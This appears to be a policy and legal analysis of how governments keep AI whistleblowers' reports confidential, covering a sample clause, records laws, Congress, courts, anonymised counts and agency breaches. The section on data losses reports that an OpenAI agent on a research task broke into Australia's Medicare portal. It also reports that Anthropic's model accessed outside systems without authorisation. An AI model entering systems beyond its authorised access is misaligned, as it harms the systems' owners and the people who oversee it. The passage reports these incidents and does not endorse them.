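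Public summaries can let people monitor the agency without reading the reports, but only if they cover reports the agency never reviewed. Both the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act call for an anonymised annual report on incidents that officials have reviewed. Officials must review what developers send but "may" review what members of the public send, so an agency that left an employee's warning unread wouldn't have to include it. The summary should state how many reports the agency received and how many it closed without action.

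When there are few developers, published counts of reports can reveal who made them. For example, "one report about biological testing at a company with two frontier models" nearly identifies the whistleblower. Combining categories or publishing the details a year later would reduce the risk.

### A sample clause

This draft is for a federal bill. "Agency" means a federal agency, but the clause also binds state officials who receive a copy of a report from a federal agency.

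| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| (a) A protected report is information about a danger or violation of law in the development or use of AI that an individual, named or anonymous, gives an agency. It includes attachments, and agency records to the extent that they reveal its contents. The agency shall treat it as given in confidence unless the sender says otherwise. | The sender's job doesn't matter, and an engineer who forgets to write "confidential" loses nothing. |
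| (b) No agency may disclose from a protected report (1) anything, including the report's existence, that could reasonably be expected to identify the sender; (2) technical detail that could reasonably be expected to help someone cause death, serious injury or widespread damage; or (3) trade secrets or confidential commercial information, whoever owns them. | Each category gets a duty, because release would be irreversible. Hazardous detail needs no commercial value and no link to law enforcement. |
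| (c) An agency may withhold the rest until it closes the matter or two years pass, whichever is sooner. Its inspector general may approve one extension of a year. | Closing a case without action opens the file instead of sealing it. |
| (d) Section 552(b)(3) of title 5 exempts information that this section requires or allows an agency to withhold. No state or local records law may require its release. | This meets the 2009 citation rule and protects copies held by states. |
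| (e) An agency may share a protected report only with officials who need it to act on the danger or violation, and this section binds them. It does not limit disclosure to Congress or the courts. | The protections follow the report. Congress and the courts need rules of their own. |
| (f) An agency need not notify a company of a protected report, or of a request or lawsuit for one, unless it intends to release information that the company could claim under (b)(3). | The company gets a hearing when it could lose something, and otherwise gets no hint of a leak. |
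| (g) Agencies shall store protected reports at least as securely as federal rules require for moderate-impact systems. An official who knowingly violates (b) or (e) commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of one year, unless another law protects the disclosure. The sender may sue the United States for losses from any violation. | The standard comes from the 2022 cyber law and the sentence from the 2002 infrastructure law. |
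| (h) This section does not protect information that an agency lawfully obtains elsewhere, and agencies may use protected reports to enforce the law. | A company can't hide a document by having someone report it. |
| (i) Each year every agency shall publish how many protected reports it received, read, investigated and closed without action. | Unread reports count. |

### The clause applied to the sample report

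Suppose the engineer sends the 12 pages to the Commerce Department, and a journalist requests them three years later, after the case has closed.

The clause works best for part (c), the prompts. Commerce must withhold them and does not have to show that they have commercial value or that Commerce enforces any law. The duty ends once every available model has stopped responding to the prompts, because they no longer help anyone cause harm. Someone would have to test whether the models still respond, and an agency has little incentive to do so unless a requester asks.

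The training method in part (d) stays private as long as it remains a trade secret. The test results in part (b) are a harder case. If the scores aren't hazardous in themselves, Commerce must decide whether they are confidential commercial information, as it would have had to under Exemption 4. A drafter could settle the question by adding "test results" to the list, but this would hide some of the best evidence that a product is dangerous, so it seems better to accept some uncertainty.

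For part (e), the clause protects the engineer's name but not necessarily the names of colleagues. FOIA's privacy exemptions can cover those, and they require weighing privacy against the public interest in disclosure. That balancing makes sense when the names may include both a junior colleague copied into a message and the executive who cancelled the test.

Part (a), the statement about the skipped test, gives the least satisfying result. The time limit has passed, so Commerce should release it unless doing so would identify the engineer, which (b)(1) forbids. If only six people knew about the test, the page could identify the engineer, and Commerce might have to release a vaguer sentence, such as "a developer did not complete a required safety test", without the company's name or the date. If Commerce applies the identity rule too cautiously, the time limit could have little effect. Commerce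 should ask the engineer first if it can do so safely, since someone who has left the industry or spoken publicly may be happy to see the page released.

### The case against secrecy

One objection is that confidentiality clauses help companies and agencies bury warnings. An agency that received the engineer's report and did nothing would have a strong reason to call the file too sensitive to release. If the model later hurt people, families and journalists might never learn that officials had been warned. A broad AI exemption could bring back the secrecy that Congress passed FOIA to end.

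Some of the current bills justify this suspicion. Under the June draft, the Center could publish information from an AI organisation only if the organisation agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the related activity. A developer could give the Center evidence of a dangerous capability and then block its publication. The AI Incident Reporting Act is more balanced, because officials could still use a report to prevent harm, but neither arrangement should be a model for employees' reports.

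The main reply is that without confidentiality the engineer may stay silent, and then the public learns nothing either way. With a confidential report, at least one official knows. This is a convincing reason to keep the engineer's identity confidential, along with prompts and training methods, which would tell the public little about the government anyway. It is a much less convincing reason to withhold the statement that a company skipped a test. Employees need to know that nobody will learn who they are, but many would presumably like the public to learn what they reported.

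Nobody has good evidence of how many more people would report under a strict confidentiality rule than under a moderate one. If most employees stay quiet because they fear exposure, even a small chance of release could deter many reports. But if employees mainly doubt that officials will act, secrecy could make things worse by removing the pressure on officials.

Legislators could deal with the objection in several ways. They could let a judge order release when the public interest clearly outweighs the harm, though an engineer deciding whether to report can't predict what a judge will think years later. They could have an inspector general read every report that an agency closes without action, which would provide oversight without making anything public. They could also require agencies to publish a warning, without identifying or hazardous details, when people are in immediate danger.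 The inspector general's review seems the most valuable option, because the inspector general could find an ignored warning while there may still be time to act on it, whereas a records request usually comes after the harm.

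## Passing a report to legislators, other agencies and courts

An agency that has kept the engineer's 12 pages private may still have good reasons to share them. The Attorney General's staff might want a federal biologist to look at the prompts in part (c), or a committee might ask why the company skipped a required test. Each copy is then subject to the recipient's rules, which can be much weaker than the sender's.

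### What California and New York require before sharing

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services (OES) send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

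The rule requires the office to consider the risks but doesn't require it to reduce them. An office that considered them carefully and then sent all 12 pages would comply. It doesn't have to redact anything, get a promise from the recipient, write down its reasons or tell the engineer. The list of risks also omits the employee's identity, so the office could remove the training method in part (d), keep every name in part (e), and still follow the rule.

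New York requires even less. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the office that receives incident reports "may consider, at its discretion" the same four risks, so it can ignore them without breaking any rule in that section. Most of the other factors the section suggests for deciding whether to share, such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies, are reasons to send a report. The office can send it to any "other governmental entities", which is broader than California's list.

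But the New York section covers only incident reports and companies' risk summaries. The sample report describes no incident, so agencies would share it under New York's general law, with no special rule about what the sender must consider.

An agency in either state can do more than its statute requires by sending part (c) to the biologist, and part (a) with a short description of the test results to the committee. Hardly any recipient needs part (e). The agency should also ask the engineer first, if it can do so safely.

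### Which protections travel with the copy

SB 53's public records exemption still applies to a copy sent to another California agency. It doesn't apply to a copy sent to a federal agency, because a state law can't create an exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). New York's law expressly exempts transferred incident reports, but only from New York's own records law.

| Who receives California's copy | Records law that applies | Main protection there |
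|---|---|---|
| Another California agency, or the Governor | California Public Records Act | SB 53's exemption |
| California Legislature | Legislative Open Records Act | That act's own exemptions |
| Federal agency | FOIA | FOIA's exemptions only |
| Congress | None | Internal rules and the recipients' discretion |

Under the California Legislature's *Government Code section 7921.505*, an agency that gives an exempt record to a member of the public generally waives the exemption for everyone. The agency keeps the exemption if it gives the record to another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential. Only people whom the head of the receiving agency has authorised in writing may then see the record. The sender should get this agreement before it shares the record.

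A written promise matters for federal recipients too. FOIA's protection for confidential sources expressly includes state agencies, so California's Attorney General could be the "source" if a federal enforcement agency accepts the report in confidence. Exemption 4 also covers information from state governments, so the training method should remain exempt. The Trade Secrets Act adds some protection for it, because the Act binds federal officials but not California's. The prompts are less protected, since a federal agency with no enforcement powers may have no exemption for them.

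The California Legislature has its own records law, the *Legislative Open Records Act* (2007), which doesn't require it to release complaints it has received or records that another state law exempts. A committee could cite SB 53 as that other law. A requester might reply that SB 53 exempts reports only from a different act, but a court would probably side with the committee, because the clause would have little effect if it didn't let the Legislature use exemptions in other laws.

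The bigger danger is that staff will put the report in a bill file by mistake. Committees must keep an official file on each bill, including background material they receive, and the public can inspect it. Letters from private citizens lose their usual exemption from disclosure when they go into such a file. The current text of the law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets a committee treat communications as confidential, but only as an exception to the rule on written commentary. Staff working on an amendment to SB 53 should therefore keep the engineer's report out of the bill file.

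### Congress as a recipient

Nobody can use FOIA to get a report from Congress, but Congress has few duties to keep one private. *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers*, guidance from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a nonpartisan office that advises House staff, states that nothing restricts Congress's ability to receive, possess and use trade secrets. The whistleblower may still face restrictions on handing them over, and SB 53 may not protect a report to a member of Congress.

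Agencies can seldom refuse a congressional committee's request on the ground that a company's information is confidential. *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022), an article by the law firm Covington, describes a confidentiality law that binds one regulator but does not apply to disclosures to either house or any committee. FOIA likewise gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. In the 1970s, the courts refused to stop the FTC from sending Ashland Oil's business data to a House subcommittee, as the company had asked. An agency that shares a record with Congress can usually still withhold it from everyone else. The D.C. Circuit held in 1979 that the Army had not lost a FOIA exemption by giving an internal memorandum to a congressman.

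The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in its proceedings. The company could not sue a senator for reading the training method aloud on the Senate floor. The clause also covers investigations and other legislative work, but not everything a member does. In 1979 the Supreme Court let a scientist sue Senator William Proxmire over a newsletter and press release that mocked the scientist's research. A member who posted a dangerous prompt on social media would have a similarly weak claim to protection.

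In February 2020 Senator Rand Paul used this freedom to read out on the Senate floor the name of a person whom some media outlets had identified as the whistleblower whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment.

The House adopted a rule against this the following year. Clause 21 of its code of conduct, which the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021) reproduces, forbids members and staff to "knowingly and willfully disclose publicly" a whistleblower's identity or personally identifiable information. The rule allows disclosure if the whistleblower has consented in writing or already gone public. It also allows a committee chair to disclose the information after two-thirds of the committee has voted that doing so is in the public interest.

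The rule has several gaps for an AI engineer:

- It covers only people who report under a federal law that gives them a right to make protected disclosures to Congress. No such law exists specifically for AI, so the engineer would have to fit the report under another one, such as the law on fraud at publicly traded companies. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it would close this gap.
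- It forbids only public disclosure. A staff member who quietly told the company's lobbyist might not break it.
- It allows members to publish whatever doesn't identify the whistleblower, which could include the prompts and the training method.
- It doesn't bind the Senate, and the House adopts its rules afresh at the start of each Congress, next in January 2027.

Practice also varies by committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) lists special investigative powers that only selected committees have had. GAO (2020) found that some training on whistleblower cases is committee-specific, and staff from several committees stressed learning from direct experience. An engineer should therefore ask who in the office will read the report and where staff will keep it.

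The Ombuds sensibly advises House staff to ask for a summary before they ask for documents, because an employer may accuse the whistleblower of theft, and staff may have to testify or produce records in a later case. It also advises them to use House accounts, so that the House's lawyers hear about any subpoena. Its *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* adds that staff should let the whistleblower check a planned letter or hearing for identifying details, since a whistleblower's "facts are their signature", as the 2021 guidance puts it. The same guidance tells offices to admit that they can't guarantee confidentiality.

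### What has reached the press from Congress

In July 2022 lawyers for Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, sent a disclosure of roughly 200 pages to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. Lawmakers also received it, and a Democratic aide gave it to reporters, according to CNN's *How Twitter's security affects your security* (2022). The story appeared in August. Zatko gave CNN an interview, so the aide didn't expose a secret source, but the leak shows that one congressional aide can give journalists a whole report within weeks.

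The public copy of *Protected Disclosures of Federal Trade Commission Act*, prepared by Zatko's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, is labelled "Further Redacted for Congress", so the agencies presumably received more than the lawmakers did. Lawyers for Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, removed the names of users and lower-level employees before giving the files to Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the ‘Facebook Papers’?* (2021). A group of news organisations then obtained the versions Congress had received, as Gizmodo's *Hey Kid, Wanna See Some Leaked Facebook Docs?* explained, but the leak exposed fewer people because of the redactions.

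Congress can also publicise a warning without exposing anyone. In July 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the Associated Press a letter in which OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements. The letter described them only as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Because the letter was about contracts, it was safer to publish than a report containing technical evidence.

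Anyone sending the sample report to Congress should assume that a journalist may eventually read it. Part (a) and a general description of part (b) are enough for a committee to start asking questions. If members need to understand the prompts, an expert can brief them in person without leaving a copy.

### When the report becomes evidence

Suppose the company dismisses the engineer, who sues under SB 53. The engineer has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If it claims that the reason was copying the training documents, both sides will need to know exactly what the engineer took and sent.

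IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, points out that New York's RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. An engineer in New York would have to use the state's general whistleblower law.

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, and can subpoena an agency for its copy of a whistleblower's report. The agency can object and ask the judge to protect its source. If it must hand over the report, a protective order can limit who reads it and what they do with it. The strictest kind lets only the outside lawyers and approved experts see certain pages. In California, an agency that discloses a document in discovery or other legal proceedings doesn't waive the public records exemptions that apply to it.

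A protective order governs what the parties exchange, but documents filed with the court are normally public unless a judge seals them. SB 53 has no rule on sealing, so the ordinary rules apply. To seal a document, a California state judge must find that an overriding interest outweighs public access and would probably be harmed without sealing, and must seal no more than necessary. Federal judges in the state usually require "compelling reasons" to seal documents that bear on the merits of a case.

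The training method in part (d) should meet these tests. The engineer's lawyer has to ask for sealing anyway, because federal trade secret immunity covers documents in a retaliation suit only if the employee files them under seal. Judges are less familiar with the prompts in part (c), but the lawyer can cite the Legislature's finding in SB 53 that publishing employees' reports could threaten public safety. Part (a) will probably become public, because a judge can hardly explain a ruling on the dismissal without mentioning the skipped test. A retaliation suit could therefore make public what the Attorney General was entitled to withhold permanently.

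Sealing doesn't fully protect a report either, because hackers have broken into the federal courts' electronic filing system. Lawyers should file short extracts where they can.

If the Attorney General sues the company for breaking SB 53, the company has a right to see and challenge the evidence against it. Showing it the report wouldn't harm its trade secrets, which it already knows, but could expose the engineer. The best solution is to use the report only as a lead. Investigators can demand all the company's safety-test records for a six-month period, then rely on those copies as evidence. If they asked only for the four-page document in part (d), the company might guess who told them about it. The Ombuds recommends that House offices take a similar approach.

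This doesn't work if the engineer is the only person who can testify that a manager ordered the test skipped. The judge might let only the company's outside lawyers learn the engineer's name while the case is being prepared, but the engineer would probably have to testify openly at trial. The Attorney General may then have to choose between losing that part of the case and breaking a promise, so nobody should promise the engineer anonymity "in all circumstances".

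### How a published count can identify someone

From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the covered employee reports the office has reviewed. The annual report may not include anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety, national security, a developer's cybersecurity or an employee's confidentiality. The law doesn't explain how much aggregation is enough.

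Removing names from a report doesn't hide which company it concerns when there are so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers under SB 53's definition, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. A report about "a large frontier developer" would then have identified OpenAI.

In this invented example, five developers have 300 covered employees between them. Each employee is equally likely to report, and three send one report each. One developer is small, with ten covered employees, two of whom work on biological testing.

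| What a reader knows | People who could have sent the report in question | Chance that any one of them did |
|---|---|---|
| The office reviewed three reports | 300 | About 0.3% |
| One report concerned a smaller developer | 10 | 10% |
| That report was about biological testing, and came from someone who does that work | 2 | 50% |
| One of those two was on leave when the company skipped the test | 1 | Close to 100% |

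The last fact isn't in the summary, but the engineer's manager would know it. The office therefore has to judge whether the company could identify the engineer by combining each detail with what it already knows.

Leaving a number blank may not hide it. If the summary gives a total of three reports and states that two concerned large developers, anyone can work out that the missing number is one. Comparing documents can also reveal when a report arrived. If an official told a hearing in October that the office had received two reports, and the January summary gives three, the company knows that the third arrived in between.

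The simplest remedy is to publish fewer breakdowns. The office could give the total, the number it investigated and the number it closed without action, but leave out company sizes and topics. It could publish topics later, once several years' reports together include at least ten from three or more companies. Those thresholds are a judgement, and a cautious office might choose higher ones. A range such as "fewer than ten" would hide more, but the public couldn't tell whether the office had received nine warnings or none. Adding random errors to the figures, as the Census Bureau does to protect people in small areas, would make a count of three almost meaningless.

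Legislators would like to know which dangers employees are reporting, and they would learn less if the office gave them fewer breakdowns of the reports. The office could still describe a danger in general terms when several reports from different companies mention it, or when the employee who reported it agrees.

OES must publish its own annual summary of critical safety incidents, also starting in January 2027. SB 53 protects trade secrets and public safety in that summary but doesn't mention employee confidentiality. If an engineer reports an incident through the public channel, OES should apply the Attorney General's stricter rule anyway. New York's law has the same omission for its incident summaries, the first of which is due in 2028.

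## How government bodies have lost confidential files

An agency that applies the right exemption to every page and shares nothing it shouldn't can still lose the engineer's report through hacking or an employee's carelessness. No government body seems to have admitted losing an AI whistleblower's report. The best available evidence comes from bodies that held comparable material: security plans for chemical plants, bank examiners' emails, sealed court papers, permit applicants' addresses and an informant's notebooks.

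### The chemical security tool

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, also ran an online tool for chemical plants. Companies used it to report which dangerous chemicals they held, where their security was weak and what they planned to do about it. They also submitted the names and birth dates of people who needed vetting for terrorist ties. Like the sample report, the tool held both hazardous information and personal details.

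Hackers broke into a remote-access device for a CISA tool. In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) dated the intrusion to January 23–26, 2024, reported no evidence that anyone had taken data or got beyond the device, and said it had encrypted everything in the tool. It sent the letter on June 20, almost five months after it discovered the intrusion.

The Department of Homeland Security had already given Congress a less reassuring account in an April 2024 notice, which Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) later attached to a letter demanding answers from CISA. The department counted 506,191 people in the vetting data. It admitted that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence" because staff had limited visibility into the "antiquated" tool. Copies of the encryption keys were stored in the same environment, though CISA believed the hackers couldn't have seen them.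 Grassley was still waiting for the forensic results in March 2025, and CISA declined to comment to The Washington Times (2025).

CISA has as much cybersecurity expertise as any government body that might receive a report. Four days before the intrusion began, it ordered other agencies to deal with weaknesses in the same brand of device, and its director later told Grassley that CISA had quickly followed its own order. It was also holding files it no longer needed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA shut companies out of the tool in July 2023, when Congress let the chemical security program lapse, but took it completely offline only after finding the hackers.

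CISA couldn't warn the people it had vetted because it had never collected their contact details, so it asked the chemical companies to tell them. An agency that lost an anonymous AI report would also be unable to warn the person who sent it, and it could hardly ask the accused company to pass on the warning.

### The bank regulator's email

In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that an intruder had gained access to executives' and employees' emails, some containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances (OCC, 2025). *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reports, based on a draft letter to Congress, that the hackers had access to about 103 people's email and roughly 150,000 messages from May 2023 until early 2025. Other reports date the start to June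 2023, but either way the OCC failed to notice for about 20 months, until a Microsoft security team told it about the unusual activity.

The acting head of the OCC blamed the breach on "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings". In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said the intruder had used a service account with administrator-level privileges. Even an official who had handled the engineer's report perfectly could therefore have lost it if it had arrived by email.

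The OCC disabled the compromised accounts, brought in outside experts and began reviewing its security policies. But JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon reportedly cut back the information they shared with the regulator electronically, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*. An engineer who loses trust in an agency can choose not to report at all, whereas banks have to deal with their regulator even if they don't trust it.

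### Sealed court files

In January 2021 the U.S. Courts disclosed an "apparent compromise" of the federal courts' electronic filing system and warned that the system's weaknesses put sealed filings at particular risk. The judiciary set up a security task force that June. In 2025 it announced new protections in response to "recent escalated cyberattacks" (U.S. Courts, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System*, 2025).

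Bloomberg Government reported more than the judiciary had announced. According to its article *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025), hackers working for the Russian government had access to court systems for several years and searched specifically for sealed records. Its sources are two unnamed people and a report that Bloomberg saw only in part and that doesn't identify the attackers. The number of stolen documents does not appear to be public.

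The attackers in 2025 exploited weaknesses similar to those in the 2020 breach, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks*. So the courts had more than four years' warning, and they are now hurrying to replace the system. Meanwhile, more than 20 federal courts have prohibited electronic viewing of sealed documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025).

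Sealing a court document keeps the public from reading it, but also marks it as one of those most worth stealing. If the engineer sued over a dismissal and filed the training method under seal, a spy who got into the court's system could find it by looking for sealed documents.

### Exposure by an agency's own staff

The California Department of Justice exposed confidential data without being hacked. This case is especially relevant to AI reports because SB 53 directs employees to the state's Attorney General, who heads the department.

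On June 27, 2022, the California Department of Justice updated a public web page of firearms statistics and accidentally published the names, birth dates, home addresses and other personal data of roughly 192,000 people. They had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons between about 2012 and 2021. Staff took the data down within a day, but by then people had downloaded it more than 2,700 times, according to Government Technology's *California DOJ Exposed Data for 190K Concealed Weapons Applicants*. An independent investigation, whose results the department released that year, found that the disclosure was unintentional.

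The department has since implemented all of the investigators' recommendations, so it may now be more careful than an office that has never made such a mistake. But it made the mistake while preparing statistics from confidential files, and starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to do similar work with employees' reports. Even a perfectly secure database wouldn't prevent this kind of error or a bad redaction.

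In 2012, Compliance Week set out both sides of a dispute over whether the SEC had exposed a source in its investigation of Pipeline Trading Systems. The Wall Street Journal had reported that an SEC lawyer questioning an executive produced a notebook in which the source had recorded notes on trades, calls and meetings. The executive recognised the handwriting of a trader they had once supervised and told colleagues who the whistleblower was.

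The SEC replied in a letter, which is reproduced in *The SEC and Whitleblowers* on the law blog The Race to the Bottom. The agency called the use of the notebooks "a deliberate decision" that the lawyer had discussed beforehand with a supervisor, and denied that it had exposed anyone. Without an independent finding, it is unclear whether the source's identity was still secret when the notebooks were used. Still, an agency that redacts every name could overlook handwriting that identifies the source, so an engineer who writes comments on a printout should retype them before sending it.

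### A break-in by an AI company's agent

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The agent had been researching the cost of public healthcare. OpenAI says it reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and both OpenAI and the Australian government say there is no evidence that it saw patients' records, according to *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had also written files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining in late September.

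The government learned about the break-in only because OpenAI told it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's own account, gives the dates:

- **June 18:** the agent gets into the portal.
- **Mid-August:** OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier activity by its models.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails a public inbox that government staff check once a day.
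- **September 11:** someone reads the email.
- **September 15:** the agency that runs the portal tells Australia's signals intelligence agency.
- **September 22:** it contacts OpenAI for details.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government was also slow, taking 11 days after reading the email to ask OpenAI for more information. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. Information Age also reported that by November the government was planning stricter rules for AI.

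The lost files were close to harmless, and nothing suggests that the agent was looking for information about OpenAI. The case is still relevant because the intruder belonged to a company that employees might report. An agent with an innocent task, such as summarising what regulators have published about its developer, might break into a complaints portal in the same way. The agency would then depend on the accused company to discover the break-in and disclose it. The company's logs might also contain parts of the report, including the engineer's name.

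Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. By September 2026 it had found four cases of its model accessing outside systems without authorisation, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

### People who already have access

Some officials leak on purpose, and agencies often can't find out who did it. In one SEC leak inquiry, listed in a Columbia Journalism Review table, investigators searched 135,000 emails, interviewed 26 employees and checked BlackBerry records, but were "unable to conclude" who had disclosed the information, or even whether that person worked at the SEC. An engineer who lost a career because of such a leak might never learn who was responsible.

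Agencies also lose track of who has access to their data. FinCEN, a unit of the Treasury, collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and gives some other agencies bulk access to them. The Treasury inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) found that FinCEN had neither documented nor periodically re-evaluated those agencies' need for bulk access, and that several of them lacked the required agreements. FinCEN accepted all 14 recommendations. The report's summary of the audit doesn't describe any theft, but such poor records would make one hard to investigate.

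One allegation about insiders concerns the National Labor Relations Board, which investigates unfair labour practices and holds sensitive data on unions. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked in the board's IT department, filed a complaint about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. He alleged that DOGE had accessed sensitive data in a way that could have led to a "significant cybersecurity breach", according to PBS News' *NLRB whistleblower claims Musk's DOGE potentially caused significant security breach* (2025).

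While Berulis was preparing the complaint, someone taped a threatening note to his door, with drone photographs of him walking near his home. His lawyer said the note clearly referred to the complaint (Clark, 2025, *DOGE whistleblower says he was stalked and threatened after raising alarm*), but could only speculate that the sender had access to the board's systems. These are claims by Berulis and his lawyer, not official findings, so they are weak evidence of a breach.

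Musk was also running the AI developer xAI at the time, which raises the question of what happens when officials have ties to a competitor. Berulis's complaint was about labour data, and there seems to be no documented case of an official passing one AI developer's secrets to another. But if a team like DOGE had broad access to an agency that held AI reports, people who answered to the owner of one developer could read about its rivals' training methods. Limiting access to officials with a need to know wouldn't help much if those same people could decide who needed to know.

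### What the evidence can support

This section includes only cases that became public, so they can't be used to estimate how often agencies lose files. That would require knowing how many agencies hold such files, how many have lost none, and how many have lost some without noticing.

Small losses are particularly likely to stay hidden. CISA had to notify the companies because the breach met a federal threshold of 100,000 people's personal data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The engineer's 12 pages might name a dozen people, too few to meet that threshold. An agency could still decide that losing the pages was a major incident because of their contents, as the OCC did with its emails, but that would be up to the agency.

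These cases could also be misleading because the targets differ from an AI report. Most of the targets were large databases or busy email systems with many users, while an office that received five reports a year could keep them on a computer with no network connection. But a foreign intelligence service would probably want a frontier training method more than it wanted most of what these bodies lost.

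| Case | How long before the body knew | Most similar part of the sample report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical security tool | Up to three days | (c), the dangerous prompts, and (e), the names |
| Bank regulator's email | About 20 months | (d), the training method, as confidential business information |
| Federal court files | Unclear, but hackers reportedly had access for years | Whatever the engineer filed under seal, probably (d) |
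| California permit data | Less than a day | (e), the names |
| SEC notebook | Disputed | Any page in the engineer's handwriting |
| Medicare portal | 85 days | None; the files were mostly statistics |

The cases do show that official status and expertise don't make a recipient safe. Hackers breached even CISA, which had warned others about them. An agency also can't assume it would notice a loss by itself. Microsoft alerted the OCC, an outside researcher and a supplier alerted CISA, and OpenAI raised the alarm in the Australian case. Ordinary email is a bad place for a report because one compromised administrator account can give an intruder access to every mailbox.

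These cases don't show that employees should withhold technical evidence from the government. That conclusion would require comparing the risk of a leak with the harm officials could prevent by reading the report, and the cases contain no information about how much harm that is.

### Whether companies do any better

A developer's own systems can be vulnerable too, which weakens any argument that its secrets are safer kept in-house. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had gained access to Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according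 to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relayed a Washington Post report.

Anthropic confirmed limited access but said its model weights, source code and users' conversations were safe. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had blocked the access the same day. If so, Anthropic did far better than the OCC. But Cathedral told Anthropic what it had done, and a foreign spy would not have. The incident also suggests that a company may protect its weights well but its staff's messages much less well. Part (e) of the sample report contains such messages.

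The agency's copy should be judged by how much it adds to the risk that the company's secrets leak. Suppose, for illustration, that the company and the agency each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing the training method over the next ten years. The chance that at least one of them loses it is 19 percent, so the agency's copy adds 9 percentage points. If the company's own chance were 50 percent, the agency's copy would add only 5 points, so a company with poor security has less reason to complain about the government's.

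This reasoning doesn't apply to the engineer's identity, because the company doesn't know who sent the report and so can't leak the name. Unless the engineer or a lawyer gives it away, the name can leak only through the agency or someone the agency tells.

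## Receiving and storing reports securely

An office makes its most important security decisions before a report arrives, when it writes its intake notice and decides which files it will accept. It then has to choose a channel, separate the report's contents, limit who can read them and plan for a leak. The storage levels and most of the time limits suggested below are judgements for a small office that expects a few AI reports a year, because the law leaves most of these details open.

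### The intake notice

Before typing anything, the sender should see a notice that explains what the office will keep private, what could force it to reveal something, and what the sender should leave out. Courts and FOIA officers may later treat the notice's wording as the government's assurance of confidentiality, so a careless template can do lasting damage. The California Department of Technology warns people who comment on SB 53's definitions that it may share all responses "with the public, with attribution to the submitter". That warning suits a public consultation but would defeat the purpose of a whistleblower form.

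An office could use a notice like this:

> We receive this report in confidence. As far as the law allows, we will keep private your identity, anything that could reveal it, and any confidential information in your report, including your employer's. We will ask you before sharing your identity outside this office. If a court or a law requires us to share it, we will warn you first if we can. Please do not use a work device or network. Do not send model weights, dangerous prompts or biological instructions. Describe them, and we will tell you if we need them.

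The phrase about the employer's information makes the promise cover more than the sender's name, and the words "as far as the law allows" keep the office from promising more than a records law permits.

The office should also state in its notice what it can't do. When the European Commission opened its AI whistleblower tool in November 2025, it warned that "currently, there is no legal protection against retaliation" for breaking a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach of the EU's AI Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Some people probably decided not to report after reading that, but they could decide before taking the risk.

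The office should save a dated copy of the notice with each report. Staff who take reports by phone or in person should read the notice aloud and record that they did.

### Choosing a channel

| Channel | What it can reveal about the sender | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | Internet address and browser details; on a work network, the employer may see the visit | A first, short description |
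| Encrypted inbox with a login code | The same traces, at every visit | Documents, and questions to an anonymous sender |
| Phone line | Phone number, voice and the phone company's records | Advice before the sender commits to anything |
| Meeting in person | Face, visitor log, security cameras and phone location | Looking at a document without keeping a copy |
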